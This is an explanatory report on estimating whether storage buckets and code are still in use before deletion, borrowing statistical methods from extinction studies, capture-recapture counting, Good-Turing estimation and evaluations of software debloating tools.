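The exact number of visits mattered little. A simpler approximate formula gave five visits in both cases, and following it would have lowered the chance of success by at most 1.5 percentage points. A team should take many short looks if each takes almost no effort to set up, as with a log, but fewer and more thorough ones make sense if each requires a meeting with another department.

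Spreading the looks out doesn't remove the need for more effort. When the rate is constant, searching for about three times the average wait for a first detection gives a 90 per cent chance of success. In one of the paper's examples, where the standard deviation is one and a half times the average, that search time is more likely than not to give a detection probability below 90 per cent. Searchers need almost three times as long to be 90 per cent sure of reaching that probability. For the same reason, a team that calculates its window from an average rate of use is likely to stop too soon.

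Moore and colleagues tested their model on two plant species that researchers had planted in a Melbourne park. They used one year's searches to predict how many plots a searcher should visit the next year, for several time budgets and travel times. The predictions, which ranged from 1 to 11 plots, were close to the numbers that would have worked best. But the model assumes that the average rate stays the same throughout the survey season, so a team can't use it to choose which months to watch. The team should first schedule observations in every season in which use is plausible.

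### Looking when use is most likely

Watching for longer can add little, as with the Houston toad, an endangered species in Texas. MacLaren, Crump and Forstner (2021), in *Optimizing the power of human performed audio surveys*, left recorders running at two breeding ponds from January to July in each of four years. They had chosen ponds with many calling males, but toads called in only about 4 per cent of five-minute intervals. About 97 per cent of the intervals with calls fell between February and April. They then simulated a human listener's visits by drawing intervals at random from those three months.

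A five-minute visit had a 6.3 per cent chance of detecting a toad's call, and a 60-minute visit had a 12.1 per cent chance. The five-minute stretches within an hour aren't independent, because on many nights the toads don't call at all. If they were, the chance for a 60-minute visit would have been about 54 per cent. Bringing the miss probability down to 5 per cent would take 47 five-minute visits (about four hours of listening) or 24 one-hour visits (24 hours). Checks of a computer system made within the same hour are also likely to repeat each other, so a team should spread them over different days.

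The listener can also choose better nights. The US Fish and Wildlife Service tells surveyors to go out when it is warm and humid, with little wind or moonlight. Following those rules lowered the number of five-minute visits needed from 47 to about 36, although roughly half the intervals with calls fell on dates that the rules excluded. On warm days with rain and falling air pressure, surveyors needed only 28 visits. However, 2017 had only five such dates, while the other three seasons had 40, 53 and 50. The researchers also chose these conditions using the same recordings on which they tested them, so the true benefit is probably smaller.

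The official guidelines require 36 five-minute visits over three years. MacLaren and colleagues consider this too few and recommend 79, the cautious end of their estimate for randomly chosen nights. Their average estimate suggests that 36 visits are about right if surveyors follow the weather rules. The argument for more visits is that the estimate is uncertain and most other ponds probably have fewer toads.

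The bucket's equivalent of a warm, wet night is the end of a month or the week before a tax deadline. A team should check for use at those times, but not only then, because some users will follow a schedule nobody thought of. Where possible, it should switch on continuous logging instead. One recorder captured about 60,000 minutes of sound a year at a single pond, while an earlier survey of the toads had used 100 minutes of listening.

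### Waiting for the right conditions

Some uses depend on irregular events. Reticulated flatwoods salamanders in Florida lay their eggs in dry pond basins in autumn, and the larvae develop only if winter rain floods the ponds at the right time. Surveyors look for the larvae with nets, so in a bad year they may find none even though adults still live nearby. Brooks and Haas (2021), in *Using historical dip net data to infer absence of flatwoods salamanders*, analysed eight years of surveys at 29 wetlands. The chance that a single survey found larvae at an occupied pond ranged from 2 per cent in the worst year to 88 per cent in the best.

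Extra surveys in a bad year help little, because if each has a 2 per cent chance of finding larvae, ten together have only an 18 per cent chance. Brooks and Haas simulated a thousand ten-year periods by drawing years at random from their data, and calculated how many years surveyors typically need. The totals below follow from their figures.

| Surveys per year | Years to reach 95% detection | Total surveys | Years to reach 99% detection | Total surveys |
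|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 3 | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 12 |
| 4 | 2 | 8 | 3 | 12 |

Spreading the surveys over more years takes fewer surveys but a longer wait. The length of the wait also depends more on chance, since with one survey a year it could take anywhere from three years to a decade to reach 99 per cent. At two ponds, surveyors found larvae in 2010 and then none for nine years, despite looking every year. In spring 2020, after a very dry summer and a wet winter, they found larvae at both ponds again. Because adults can live for 10 to 12 years, Brooks and Haas want at least ten years of evidence before anyone declares a population extinct.

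Staff read an emergency copy of a company's files only after a system fails, so the team should count failures rather than days. If staff would read a needed copy in 80 per cent of failures, independently each time, and two failures occurred during the window, the chance of seeing no reads of a needed copy is 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 per cent. If no failures occurred, that chance is 100 per cent, however long the window was. Similarly, Brooks and Haas point out that testing pond water for salamander DNA can't reveal larvae when the pond is dry.

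Some researchers tell good years from bad by first checking "bellwether" ponds, and they survey more widely only when conditions there are right for breeding. The method depends on the ponds having good years at the same time. A team can do something similar with buckets it knows people need for the same kind of event. If staff read the other year-end buckets in January but not the one in question, that is good evidence that the year-end work doesn't need it. If nobody has read any of them, the year-end work probably hasn't started, and the team should keep waiting.

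## Judging from the dates of past uses

Many buckets with no recent reads were once read often. If a program used to read a bucket every week, 90 days without a read suggests that something has changed. The same gap means little for a bucket that was read twice in three years. Ecologists face this problem when nobody has seen a species for decades, and they have developed tests that use the dates of past sightings.

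### Solow's test

The statistician Andrew Solow published the simplest of these tests in 1993. Suppose a log covers T days and contains n reads, the last of them on day t. If reads came at random times and at a constant rate throughout, each had a t/T chance of falling in the first t days. The chance that all n did so is

(t/T)^n

Suppose a storage bucket has a 400-day log with 10 reads, the last on day 300. If the bucket were still in use and reads were equally likely on any day, the chance that all 10 would fall in the first 300 days is 0.75^10, or 5.6 per cent. With only 3 reads, the chance is 42 per cent. Going 100 days without a read is therefore unusual for a bucket with 10 reads but not for one with 3.

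The result drops to 5 per cent when T reaches t × 20^(1/n). If the last read was on day 300, this happens after another 105 days without a read if there were 10 reads, 514 days if there were 3, and more than 15 years if there was only one.

The record should start on a date that doesn't depend on the reads, such as the day logging began. McCrea, Cheale and colleagues (2024) point out in *Inferring species extinction from sighting data* that if the record starts with the first read, that read no longer counts towards n. Smith and Solow (2012), in *Missing and presumed lost*, made this correction for the Caribbean monk seal, which was sighted in 1915, 1922, 1932, 1948 and 1952. Starting the record in 1915 leaves four sightings, the last of them 37 years into a 96-year record. The test gives (37/96)^4, or 2.2 per cent, so the seal is judged extinct by the usual 5 per cent standard.

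### How likely it is that use continues

Solow's formula gives the chance of such a long gap in observed use if use continues. Reading this figure as the chance that use continues is the inverse fallacy again. If a company applied the test to 1,000 buckets in steady use, about 50 of them would have a result below 5 per cent on any given day.

McCrea and colleagues also describe a Bayesian version. It assumes that nobody knew the rate of use beforehand and that, if use has stopped, it was equally likely to stop at any point in the record. The odds that use continues are then multiplied by

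(n − 1) / ((T/t)^(n−1) − 1)

For the bucket with 10 reads this is 0.73, which lowers a 50 per cent chance that use continues only to 42 per cent. For the bucket with 3 reads it is 2.6, which raises the chance to 72 per cent. The chance can rise because a stop at a random point in the 400 days would probably have come before day 300, so a read on day 300 is evidence against a stop. After 10 reads, it takes 232 days without another read for the chance to fall from 50 per cent to 5, more than twice as long as the original test takes to reach its own 5 per cent.

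A team often knows more than this version assumes. If the company retired a reporting program on day 305, the lack of observed use since day 300 is much stronger evidence that use has stopped.

### Declining use, clusters and patchy logs

The constant-rate test can be badly wrong if use was already declining. *Inferring extinction in a declining population* (Solow, 1993) sets out a second test, which assumes that the sighting rate falls exponentially until extinction. Solow applied it to 28 sightings of the black-footed ferret in Wyoming, the last in month 153 of a 229-month record. The result was 5 per cent, whereas the constant-rate formula would have given about one in 80,000.

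For the monk seal, allowing for a decline raises the result from 2.2 to 17 per cent. Smith and Solow call the assumption of a decline questionable because the sightings show no sign of one before 1952, but a decline would be hard to detect from so few sightings.

A long gap in the records can wrongly suggest that a species has died out. Botanists collected the orchid *Aeranthes arachnites* on Mauritius five times between 1960 and 1973 and then not at all up to 2000, though it was still growing there. The chance of a gap this long for a surviving orchid is about 1 per cent under the constant-rate test and 31 per cent under the declining-rate test.

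A declining sighting rate also makes a real extinction harder to detect. Solow simulated records that each contained 20 sightings and covered as much time after the extinction as before it. His test detected the extinction 85 per cent of the time when the sighting rate had fallen by 39 per cent beforehand, but only 32 per cent of the time when it had fallen by 86 per cent. He noted that, paradoxically, extinction is easier to detect in a common species than in a rare one.

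Clusters of reads make n too large. McCrea and colleagues suggest counting sightings on the same date at the same place as one. If the 10 reads in the example came from three runs of a report that opens several files, n is 3, and the result is 42 per cent instead of 5.6 per cent.

If the amount of recording varied, a team can count days of working logs instead of calendar days. If logging ran for all of the first 300 days but only half of the last 100, the result for 10 reads becomes (300/350)^10, or 21 per cent. Jobs on a fixed schedule break the assumption of random times, but a gap in their use is stronger evidence, because one missed run may be enough to show that the job has stopped.

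Two later methods don't require the team to specify how the rate changed. The cruder one uses only the last two dates, and divides the gap between them by the sum of that gap and the silence since the last use. A bucket last read on days 280 and 300 scores 20/120, or 17 per cent, on day 400. The score falls to 5 per cent only when the silence is 19 times as long as the gap.

Roberts and Solow's method, called optimal linear estimation, typically uses the last five to ten sightings. It relies on a mathematical result that the latest dates in a long record follow roughly the same type of distribution, whatever the pattern of the whole record. For the dodo, last reliably seen in 1662, it gives an estimated extinction date of 1690. The 95 per cent range is wide, from 1669 to 1797, because sightings had become so rare that the last two were 24 years apart.

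Some records also contain doubtful uses, such as a read by an account that nobody can identify. *Uncertain sightings and the extinction of the Ivory-billed Woodpecker* presents a Bayesian method for such records and applies it to 39 certain and 29 uncertain sightings. The evidence multiplied the odds of extinction by about four, which would leave a 20 per cent chance of survival if the odds had been even beforehand. McCrea and colleagues warn that the conclusion for this bird depends on whether certain and uncertain sightings are assumed to arise from the same process.

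They also warn that sightings alone can't show whether a method's assumptions hold. They advise choosing one method based on how the record was produced, rather than trying several. For a bucket, that means finding out what read it and how the logging worked. The constant-rate test is a reasonable choice when nothing points to a decline. *Examining the Extinction of the Barbary Lion* cites a comparison in which this simple model fitted the records of possibly extinct North American birds at least as well as more complex models did.

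### Tests on populations that really died out

People rarely see the last member of a species die, so researchers have tested these methods in the laboratory. For *Extinction and environmental change*, Clements (2014) kept 150 dishes of single-celled pond organisms and checked them three times a week for 163 days. He then simulated incomplete searches and used optimal linear estimation to infer when each population had died out.

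When the simulated searches covered less and less of the dish over time, the estimates were wrong by 4.1 days on average. Randomly dropping about half the sightings as well raised the average error to 50.2 days, almost all of it from dating the extinction too early. This is the dangerous error for someone deciding what to delete, because they may delete something still in use. A company could cause the same error by logging only a sample of requests to save money and sampling a smaller share as a bucket gets quieter.

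Other tests found the same weakness. Rivadeneira, Hunt and Roy simulated seven methods in *The use of sighting records to infer species extinctions* (2009) and found that many performed poorly when the chance of recording a species fell over time. *Effects of recent environmental change on accuracy of inferences of extinction status* (2014) compared six methods on laboratory and wild populations. Optimal linear estimation was the most reliable overall, though no method was best in every case. It was most accurate with more than 10 sightings, and many of the buckets a team is unsure about will have fewer reads than that.

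Including search effort in the calculation helps, but doesn't solve the problem. *An experimental test of a Bayesian method for inferring extinction* (Clements, Lee and McCarthy, 2014) found that a method that included effort generally beat the Bayesian version of Solow's test. However, when organisms were hard to detect, it tended to give them a low chance of survival before they had died out. A prior of 0.5 worked better than 0.1 or 0.9, but this only weakly supports using 0.5 elsewhere, because the test used only laboratory populations that died out and simulated ones that declined, whereas many quiet buckets stay in use.

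### Whether a longer silence is safer

People often assume that the longer something has gone unused, the safer it is to delete, and Meta's engineers have said that long disuse makes problems less likely. When use comes at random times, each further day without a read lowers the chance that a bucket is needed. But if some needed buckets are read far more often than others, that chance falls much more slowly than it would if all of them were read at the average rate.

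Suppose half of a company's buckets are needed. Half of the needed ones have a read every 10 days on average, and the other half have one a year. After s days, the share of needed buckets that have shown no reads is

0.5 × e^(−s/10) + 0.5 × e^(−s/365)

The first term, for the busy buckets, almost disappears within two months. After that, nearly every needed bucket with no reads so far is one that is read yearly, and the second term shrinks slowly. The table compares this with a company where all the needed buckets are read at the same average rate, about once every 19 days.

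| Days without a read | Chance the bucket is needed, mixed rates | Chance the bucket is needed, single rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 30 | 33% | 18% |
| 90 | 28% | 1% |
| 180 | 23% | 0.01% |
| 365 | 16% | under 0.01% |
| 730 | 6% | under 0.01% |

The first 30 days without an observed use reduce the odds that the item is needed by about half, but the 30 days after day 90 reduce them by only 8 per cent. This happens with any mixture of rates, because the average of e^(−rs) over different rates r is always greater than e^(−rs) at the average rate.

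Real rates will vary more smoothly than this. If they follow an exponential distribution with average r, the miss probability after s days is 1/(1 + rs). With an average of one read every 30 days, 25 per cent of needed buckets would show no reads in 90 days, compared with 5 per cent if all had the same rate. After a year the figure is still 7.6 per cent, and halving it takes about another 13 months.

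Researchers found 203 species on the seabed near Boston's sewage outfall in 1996, but 49 of them were missing from their 2007 samples. Smith and Solow fitted a model in which some species were more likely than others to turn up in a sample, and estimated that only about 6 per cent of the 203, or 12 species, had really gone. On that estimate, about three-quarters of the 49 were still there. Most of the 49 had been rare in the first place.

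A bucket's past reads help show how often it is used, which a fixed cut-off such as 90 days ignores. But a bucket can have both frequent and infrequent users. Suppose a website reads it about once a day for 300 days and then stops, while an accountant opens it once a year. After 10 days without a read, Solow's formula gives a probability of about one in 19,000. The team can conclude that the website has stopped using the bucket, but it has learned almost nothing about whether the accountant still uses it. The team should therefore apply the test to each account's reads separately.

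### Species that turned up again

Ecologists once declared a species extinct if nobody had seen it for 50 years. Scheffers, Yong and colleagues (2011), in *The World's Rediscovered Species*, counted 351 species of amphibians, birds and mammals that people had found again over the previous 122 years. These species had been missing for an average of 61 years, with a range of 3 to 331.

Researchers had classed only 106 of the 351 as extinct. Another 153 had not been recorded since scientists first described them. If the record starts with that first find, there are no later sightings to enter into Solow's formula, and the result is 100 per cent however long the gap. The same problem arises for a bucket with one recorded read and no known start date.

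Scheffers and colleagues counted only species that reappeared, so their figures don't give the chance that a missing species is alive. Estimates of that chance depend heavily on which species count as missing. Fisher and Blomberg (2011), in *Correlates of rediscovery and the detectability of extinction in mammals*, found that people often rediscover mammals with long gaps in their records. Australian Geographic reported the study under the headline *A third of 'extinct' mammals are alive*. *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity* puts the share at about 1 per cent, because it compares four rediscovered mammals with all 351 mammals known to have died out in the past 126,000 years, many of which disappeared in prehistory.

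The cause of a disappearance also mattered. Fisher and Blomberg found that scientists were much more likely to misclassify a species as extinct if it had declined from habitat loss than from hunting, disease or introduced predators, unless its range was very small. Similarly, a team can be surer that use has ended if it knows someone shut down the program doing the reads than if reads only became rarer as the company reorganised.

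In *Extinct or still out there?* (2017), Lee and colleagues analysed 99 mammals to try to separate the chance that a species is extinct from the time it takes to find a surviving one. Their model comes from medicine, where researchers use it to separate the chance of a cure from the survival time of patients who aren't cured. According to Oxford Mathematics, large mammals that people had searched for three to six times were likely to reappear within 50 years if they reappeared at all, while rodent-sized ones could reappear after more than a century. The Saudi gazelle still had a 5 per cent chance of survival after 79 years, partly because few people had looked for it.

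*What factors influence the rediscovery of lost tetrapod species?*, by Lindken, Anderson and colleagues, reports that rediscoveries of amphibians, birds and mammals are slowing. Most of the species still missing could be extinct, or searchers could have already found the easy ones. Small, nocturnal and underground species tend to stay lost longer, according to Mongabay's *We're losing species faster than we can find them, study shows* (2024). The slowdown alone doesn't show which explanation is right. Similarly, if a company gets fewer complaints about deleted buckets each month, it may have deleted only unneeded ones, or the remaining users may be those who rarely check.

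Believing that a species is extinct can also prolong the period without sightings. Scheffers and colleagues describe the Cebu flowerpecker, a Philippine bird thought extinct for almost 40 years before its rediscovery in 1996. During that time few people looked for it, and nobody protected the remaining forest, which deteriorated further. A team can make the same mistake by labelling a storage bucket unused and then switching off its access log.

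## Estimating the dependencies that no search has found

Suppose a company plans to close an old cloud account and wants to list every program that depends on the account's buckets. It searches its code for the buckets' names and checks the access logs, but each method will miss some programs. The overlap between the two lists helps the company estimate how many programs are on neither.

### Two searches and their overlap

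Suppose code search finds 40 dependencies, the logs reveal 30, and 24 are on both lists, so the company knows of 46. Code search found 24 of the 30 dependencies in the logs, or 80 per cent. If it also finds 80 per cent of all dependencies, then 40 is 80 per cent of the total:

total = 40 × 30 / 24 = 50

That leaves about 4 dependencies that neither method found. This way of estimating is called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to count animals by catching some, tagging and releasing them, then catching a second sample. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, the more tagged animals the second sample contains, the smaller the whole population is likely to be.

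The estimate of 4 is uncertain even if the method's assumptions hold. The total has a 95 per cent margin of error of about 5, so the number missed could be from zero to about nine. The uncertainty is much greater when the overlap is small. If code search found 12 dependencies and the logs 10, with 2 on both lists, the estimated total would be 60, but one more match would lower it to 40.

### When both searches miss the same things

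The calculation assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that code search is just as likely to find a dependency whether or not it appears in the logs. If both methods tend to miss the same dependencies, the estimate is too low.

Suppose 80 programs depend on the buckets. Forty of them are in the company's main code repository, where code search finds 90 per cent and the logs reveal 65 per cent. The other 40 are rarely run spreadsheets and suppliers' scripts, and each method finds only 10 per cent of those. On average, code search finds 40 programs, the logs reveal 30, and about 24 are on both lists. These are the same counts as before, so the company again estimates that it has missed 4 programs, when it has actually missed 34.

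The opposite error happens when the methods cover different things. If the company searches mainly the engineers' code but logs mainly the finance department's buckets, few programs will be on both lists and the estimated total will be too high. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (2021) describes the same problem with lists of people from different regions. It assumes independence between lists only among people who share recorded characteristics such as region.

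The company could likewise make separate estimates for repository programs and for everything else. In the example, this removes the bias but leaves very little data on the second group. Each method finds about 4 of the 40 programs in that group, and about two-thirds of the time, no program is on both lists, so the formula divides by zero. Chapman's version avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result, but with 4 programs on each list and none on both, it gives an estimate of 24 programs instead of 40.

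### What asking the owners adds

The company could also ask the owners of its programs which ones use the buckets. Suppose the owners name 40 of the 80 programs, and are equally likely to name a repository program or a spreadsheet. The two earlier searches together found 46 programs, including about 23 of the 40 that the owners named. The estimated total is 46 × 40 / 23 = 80, which is correct.

*Capture-recapture analysis of all-cause mortality data in Bohol, Philippines* uses a similar approach to estimate unreported deaths. Two official sources depended heavily on each other, so the researchers merged them and compared the result with church records.

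But owners probably know their repository programs better than their old spreadsheets. If they name 80 per cent of the repository programs and 20 per cent of the spreadsheets, they still name 40 programs, but the earlier searches had already found about 32 of those, so the estimated total falls to 57.

Keeping the three lists separate gives a better estimate. Let n with the letters C, L and O stand for the number of programs found only by those methods, so that n_CL is the number found by code search and the logs but not named by owners. The number that all three missed is then

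n_none = (n_CLO × n_C × n_L × n_O) / (n_CL × n_CO × n_LO)

This formula allows any two lists to depend on each other, but it assumes that their dependence, measured as an odds ratio, is the same for programs on the third list as for the rest. The table shows the average results for the example.

| Method | Programs found | Estimated total | True total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code search and logs | 46 | 50 | 80 |
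| Code search and logs merged, compared with owners | 54 | 57 | 80 |
| Three separate lists | 54 | 71 | 80 |

A third list can help a great deal. In *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026), 95 per cent intervals estimated from two related logs contained the true count in only 10 of 277 test runs. Adding a record of the system's final state raised this to 269.

Even with three lists, the estimate depends on an assumption that the company can't confirm from the lists. *The Central Role of the Identifying Assumption in Population Size Estimation* (2021) stresses that no such assumption suits every case. The company should therefore choose a third method that fails for different reasons than the other two. A list of owners compiled from the access log, for example, would add almost nothing.

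### Good-Turing and the users seen once

A single log also contains information about users it has not yet recorded. Suppose a busy bucket's log shows 200 reads by 12 programs. Five programs read it once, three read it twice, and the other four account for the remaining 189 reads. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next read comes from a program never seen before is

programs seen exactly once / reads recorded = 5 / 200 = 2.5%

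For 195 of the 200 reads in the log, the same program made at least one other read. Each of the other five is the only read by its program. Without that read, the program would have been unknown, so about 2.5 per cent of reads come from a program that appears nowhere else in the log.

According to The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing*, Alan Turing and I. J. Good developed the method while breaking German naval codes in the Second World War. On average it slightly overestimates, because it treats each read as if the log held only the other 199. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (2026) confirmed this in simulations, where the average estimate never fell below the true value.

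The statistician Anne Chao found a lower bound on the number of unseen users. If f1 users appear once and f2 appear twice, the number who never appear is at least about

f1² / (2 × f2) = 25 / 6, or about 4

If all the programs read the bucket at random times and at the same average rate, this formula gives the expected number of unseen programs. If their rates differ, the true number is likely to be higher. With counts this small, the bound is only a rough estimate, since a fourth program seen twice would lower it to about 3. A high value is a good reason to keep looking, but a low one doesn't show that few programs remain unseen.

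Both results depend on what the team counts as a use. If the 200 reads came from 60 program runs, and eight of the 12 programs ran only once, the chance that the next run is by a new program is 8/60, or 13 per cent. Counting runs is usually more useful, because if the team counted reads, a program that opened 30 files in its only run would count as seen 30 times.

A small Good-Turing estimate can also be accurate even when deletion is unsafe. If eight programs each read a bucket every day for 90 days, no program appears exactly once, so the estimate is zero. An accountant who opens the bucket once a year would make only about one in 3,000 reads, however important that read might be.

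### Software testing as species discovery

Software testers have used these estimates to decide when to stop looking for bugs. A fuzzer is a program that runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs. Böhme (2018), in *STADS*, treated each input as an animal caught in a survey and each path through the software as a species. If the fuzzer has found no security flaw, the chance that the next input takes a new path is an upper limit on the chance that it reveals a flaw, provided the tester would recognise it.

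Böhme tested the approach by fuzzing six programs for a total of 8.2 months. The estimates were reasonably accurate and improved with more inputs, although the fuzzer chose new inputs based on earlier results instead of sampling at random.

The Good-Turing estimate can be far too high when discoveries arrive together. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th run enters a new region of the software. The number of pieces of code seen exactly once jumps from 4 to 1,021, and the Good-Turing estimate becomes 10.21, which can't be a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one such piece of code. Three of the 100 runs do, so the chance that the next run finds something new is about 3 per cent. On eight real programs, this method's median error was about a fifth of Good-Turing's. A company that counts buckets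 in use has the same problem when one year-end job opens 30 of them for the first time, and it should count that job as one discovery.

Estimates of how much remains undiscovered are harder to check, because nobody knows the true total for a large program. Liyanage, Attanayake and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing*, propose testing them on artificial programs built to have a known total. For real programs, they suggest grouping the same data into 15-minute and then 60-minute periods, since a reliable method should give similar totals for both. A team could group an access log by day and then by week, and distrust an estimate that changes a lot.

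Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, extend Good-Turing to cases that are rare in the data as well as those missing from it. Their "blind-spot mass" is the probability that a new case belongs to a category with fewer past examples than a chosen threshold. With a threshold of one, it is the quantity Good-Turing estimates. With a threshold of five, it came to 94.9 per cent both for recordings of people's wrist movements and for 275 hospital admissions.

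The match is less striking because the result depends on how finely the researchers divide the data. For the movement recordings, they used a finer division than in their other analyses. In a second set of recordings, the blind-spot mass grew as they split 14 activities into 44 and then 78 categories. They also used each category's share of the sample as its probability, which gives a category with no examples a probability of zero. Their figures therefore measure how much of the data is thinly covered but don't estimate what is missing altogether. A team that counts bucket users must also choose how finely to divide them, since treating each combination of program and file as a separate user will produce many more users seen only once.

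### From all unseen users to one bucket

Good-Turing and Chao's bound describe unseen users as a group. If 2.5 per cent of future reads in an account will come from new programs, those programs might read any bucket in the account, including ones the company already plans to keep, so 2.5 per cent is not the chance that a particular bucket with no recorded reads is needed.

Painsky (2022), in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*, considers unobserved outcomes individually. One of his examples is a New Zealand report on 58 new cancer cases in one year among Māori women and girls under 30. The report covered 75 types of cancer, 38 of which did not occur in this group. Good-Turing could estimate the combined chance of those 38, but doctors may want an upper limit for each one.

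The rule of three gives a limit for one outcome chosen in advance. If a log contains 1,000 reads across a company's buckets, none of them from a particular bucket, the 95 per cent upper limit on that bucket's share of reads is 0.3 per cent. But teams usually choose a bucket because the log shows no reads of it. Among many rarely read buckets, a few will show no reads by chance, so the limit for buckets chosen this way has to be higher.

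The standard correction raises the limit to about 0.99 per cent with 1,000 buckets, and higher as the company adds more. Painsky's limit is about 0.78 per cent however many buckets there are, and it covers all the unread ones at once. Under that limit, an unread bucket could still average nearly eight reads for every 1,000 in the log. Painsky's method also assumes that reads are independent, which they aren't when one job opens many files.

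Painsky's limit is the same for every unread bucket, but the company may know more about some of them. In *Statistical Reachability Analysis*, Lee and Böhme (2023) use the structure of a program to estimate how often it will reach a line it has not yet reached. The simplest method they consider, Laplace smoothing, adds a few imaginary runs to the observed ones. In their version, a line that the program never reached in n runs has an estimated chance of 2/(n + 4) of being reached in each run.

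Their own method starts from the nearest point that the program did reach. Suppose a billing program contains a line that reads the bucket, but only if a customer has closed an account. If the program made that check in all 1,000 recorded runs and never read the bucket, the estimated chance that a run will read it is 2/1,004, or 0.2 per cent. If it made the check in only 3 of the 1,000 runs, the estimate is 0.3 per cent × 2/7, or about 0.09 per cent. The second estimate is lower, but it depends much more on guesswork, because three runs are little evidence of what happens after the check.

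Lee and Böhme tested the methods on ten programs, using a tenth of the runs that a program would typically need to reach the target line. Their structure-based estimates were off by a factor of about 8 on average, compared with 19 for Laplace smoothing and more than 250 for Good-Turing. All ten target lines were reachable, so the test doesn't show how well the structure-based method separates rarely used code from dead code. A factor of 8 is a large error for someone deciding whether to delete a bucket. The method is still useful when a bucket appears in the code but not in the logs, because it shows which part of the program to examine.

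### Calibration on known uses

A team can measure how much its search misses by running it on resources it already knows are in use. Suppose the team picks 40 needed buckets from old incident reports and past clean-ups, and its search finds a use for 36. The estimated miss probability is 10 per cent, with a 95 per cent range of about 4 to 23 per cent. If the team initially gives a bucket a 50 per cent chance of being needed and the search finds no use, that chance falls to 9 per cent, or to 19 per cent if the miss probability is at the top of its range.

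Even if the search found all 40, it could still miss up to about 7.5 per cent of needed buckets, by the rule of three. Showing that it misses less than 1 per cent would take about 300 known cases, all of them found.

Testing a search against known uses can show that it misses most of them. In *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization*, Takamatsu, Murakami and colleagues (2026) studied volunteers who were removing unneeded parts from a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One volunteer's text search missed a use because a dot came before the name, and deleting that part broke the proof's build. The researchers then tested two text searches on 1,000 of the proof's files, using a list of 88,003 real uses taken from the compiled code. A simple search found 16.1 per cent of the uses in other files. A better one, which applied some of Lean's rules for shortening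 names, found 45.2 per cent.

The text searches also reported uses that didn't exist. About 18 per cent of the simple search's matches were false, which raised the capture-recapture estimate to 1.22 times the true number of uses. A false match can't appear on a correct second list, so the calculation counts it as a real use that the second method missed. A company should therefore check that each line of code its search finds refers to the bucket before it compares the results with the logs.

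The known cases must also come from a source other than the search being tested. If the team picks its 40 buckets from the access log, a search of that log will find all of them, so the test can't be used to detect blind spots. The 80 per cent success rate for code search in the first example was a calibration that used the logs as the source of known cases. It went wrong when the logs contained mostly programs that were easy for code search to find. Incident reports and past clean-ups have a milder version of this bias, since they omit users whom nobody ever noticed.

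Teams can create some of the harder cases. Takamatsu and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers put 15 to 29 real defects back into each of four documents, so they knew how many there were for inspectors to find. A company could have a harmless program read a test bucket once a month from an employee's laptop, then check whether its usual search finds the program. This tests only the kinds of use somebody thought to plant, so the company should also add each dependency it later discovers by accident to its set of known cases.

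## How often things judged unused turned out to be needed

Researchers have measured how often removing something that looked unused was a mistake, mostly for program code and access permissions. They count *false removals*, where something needed was removed, and *false retentions*, where something unneeded was kept. A rule that removes nothing makes no false removals, so neither figure means much without the other.

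Most of these studies report false removals as a share of the items that were needed. A team must combine this miss probability with the prior probability that an item is needed to find what share of its deletions were mistakes.

### Deleting code that the tests did not run

Software debloating tools shrink a program by deleting code that its user doesn't need. Many run the program on sample inputs, called test cases, and delete any code that didn't run. Researchers have mostly checked the results with more test cases, which can easily miss the same needed code.

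Bilal, Zaffar and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Code Debloating with Ground Truth-based Evaluation*, made the comparison by hand instead. They chose one function to keep in each of 11 programs. For mkdir, this was creating a folder with particular permissions. Two researchers then independently went through each program and kept the lines that contributed to the chosen function, handled important errors or made the function run better. Their agreement averaged 0.93 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

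The table shows how the output of seven tools compared with the hand-made versions, on average.

| Tool | How it chooses what to delete | Needed code removed | Unneeded code kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chisel | Deletes pieces as long as the tests still pass | 73% of lines | 10% of lines |
| Blade | Deletes pieces as long as the tests still pass | 71% of lines | 9% of lines |
| Cov | Deletes lines that the tests didn't run | 55% of lines | 24% of lines |
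| CovA | Like Cov, but keeps some related code | 29% of lines | 57% of lines |
| Trimmer | Analyses the code without running tests | 6% of functions | 66% of functions |
| LMCAS | Analyses the code without running tests | 5% of functions | 85% of functions |
| OCCAM | Analyses the code without running tests | 0% of functions | 80% of functions |

The last three tools look safer partly because Bilal and colleagues could score them only by whole functions (named blocks of code), so a function that lost half its lines would still count as kept. The difference is too large for this to be the only reason. Nearly all the false removals by LMCAS and Trimmer came from one program, date, where they removed 48 and 37 per cent of the needed functions respectively. The averages also leave out failed runs, such as Cov's attempt on the web server nginx, which produced code with 1,489 compiler errors.

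The share of deletions that were mistakes depends heavily on how much of the program was needed. Blade removed 89 per cent of the needed lines from uniq, which filters out duplicate lines, and 94 per cent from the text editor sed. But only 36 per cent of uniq was needed, compared with 92 per cent of sed, whose scripts can call on almost any of its features. The published line counts imply that about 34 per cent of the lines Blade deleted from uniq were needed, and about 92 per cent of those it deleted from sed.

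### Code for the day something goes wrong

Much of the needed code that the test-based tools removed handled failures. Cov, for example, removed the part of mkdir that reports an error when the operating system can't create a folder. To trigger that code, a tester would have to break something outside the program, perhaps by simulating a disk fault. According to Bilal and colleagues, no existing debloating test suite tries this. They conclude that more test cases of the usual kind wouldn't help, because those change only what the user types.

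Other code prevents failures, so it leaves no trace when it works. The file-deletion program rm contains a check that stops it from following the entries "." and "..", which stand for the current folder and the one above it. When Blade removed the check and tested the altered program, rm deleted the test system's /bin directory, where basic commands are stored, and the debloating process crashed. Blade also removed locks that stop two parallel tasks in the sort program from changing the same list at once. A program without such locks may pass every test and fail only under heavy load.

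A test suite that never causes a disk failure won't run these lines, just as a log from a period without outages won't contain reads of an emergency copy in a storage bucket.

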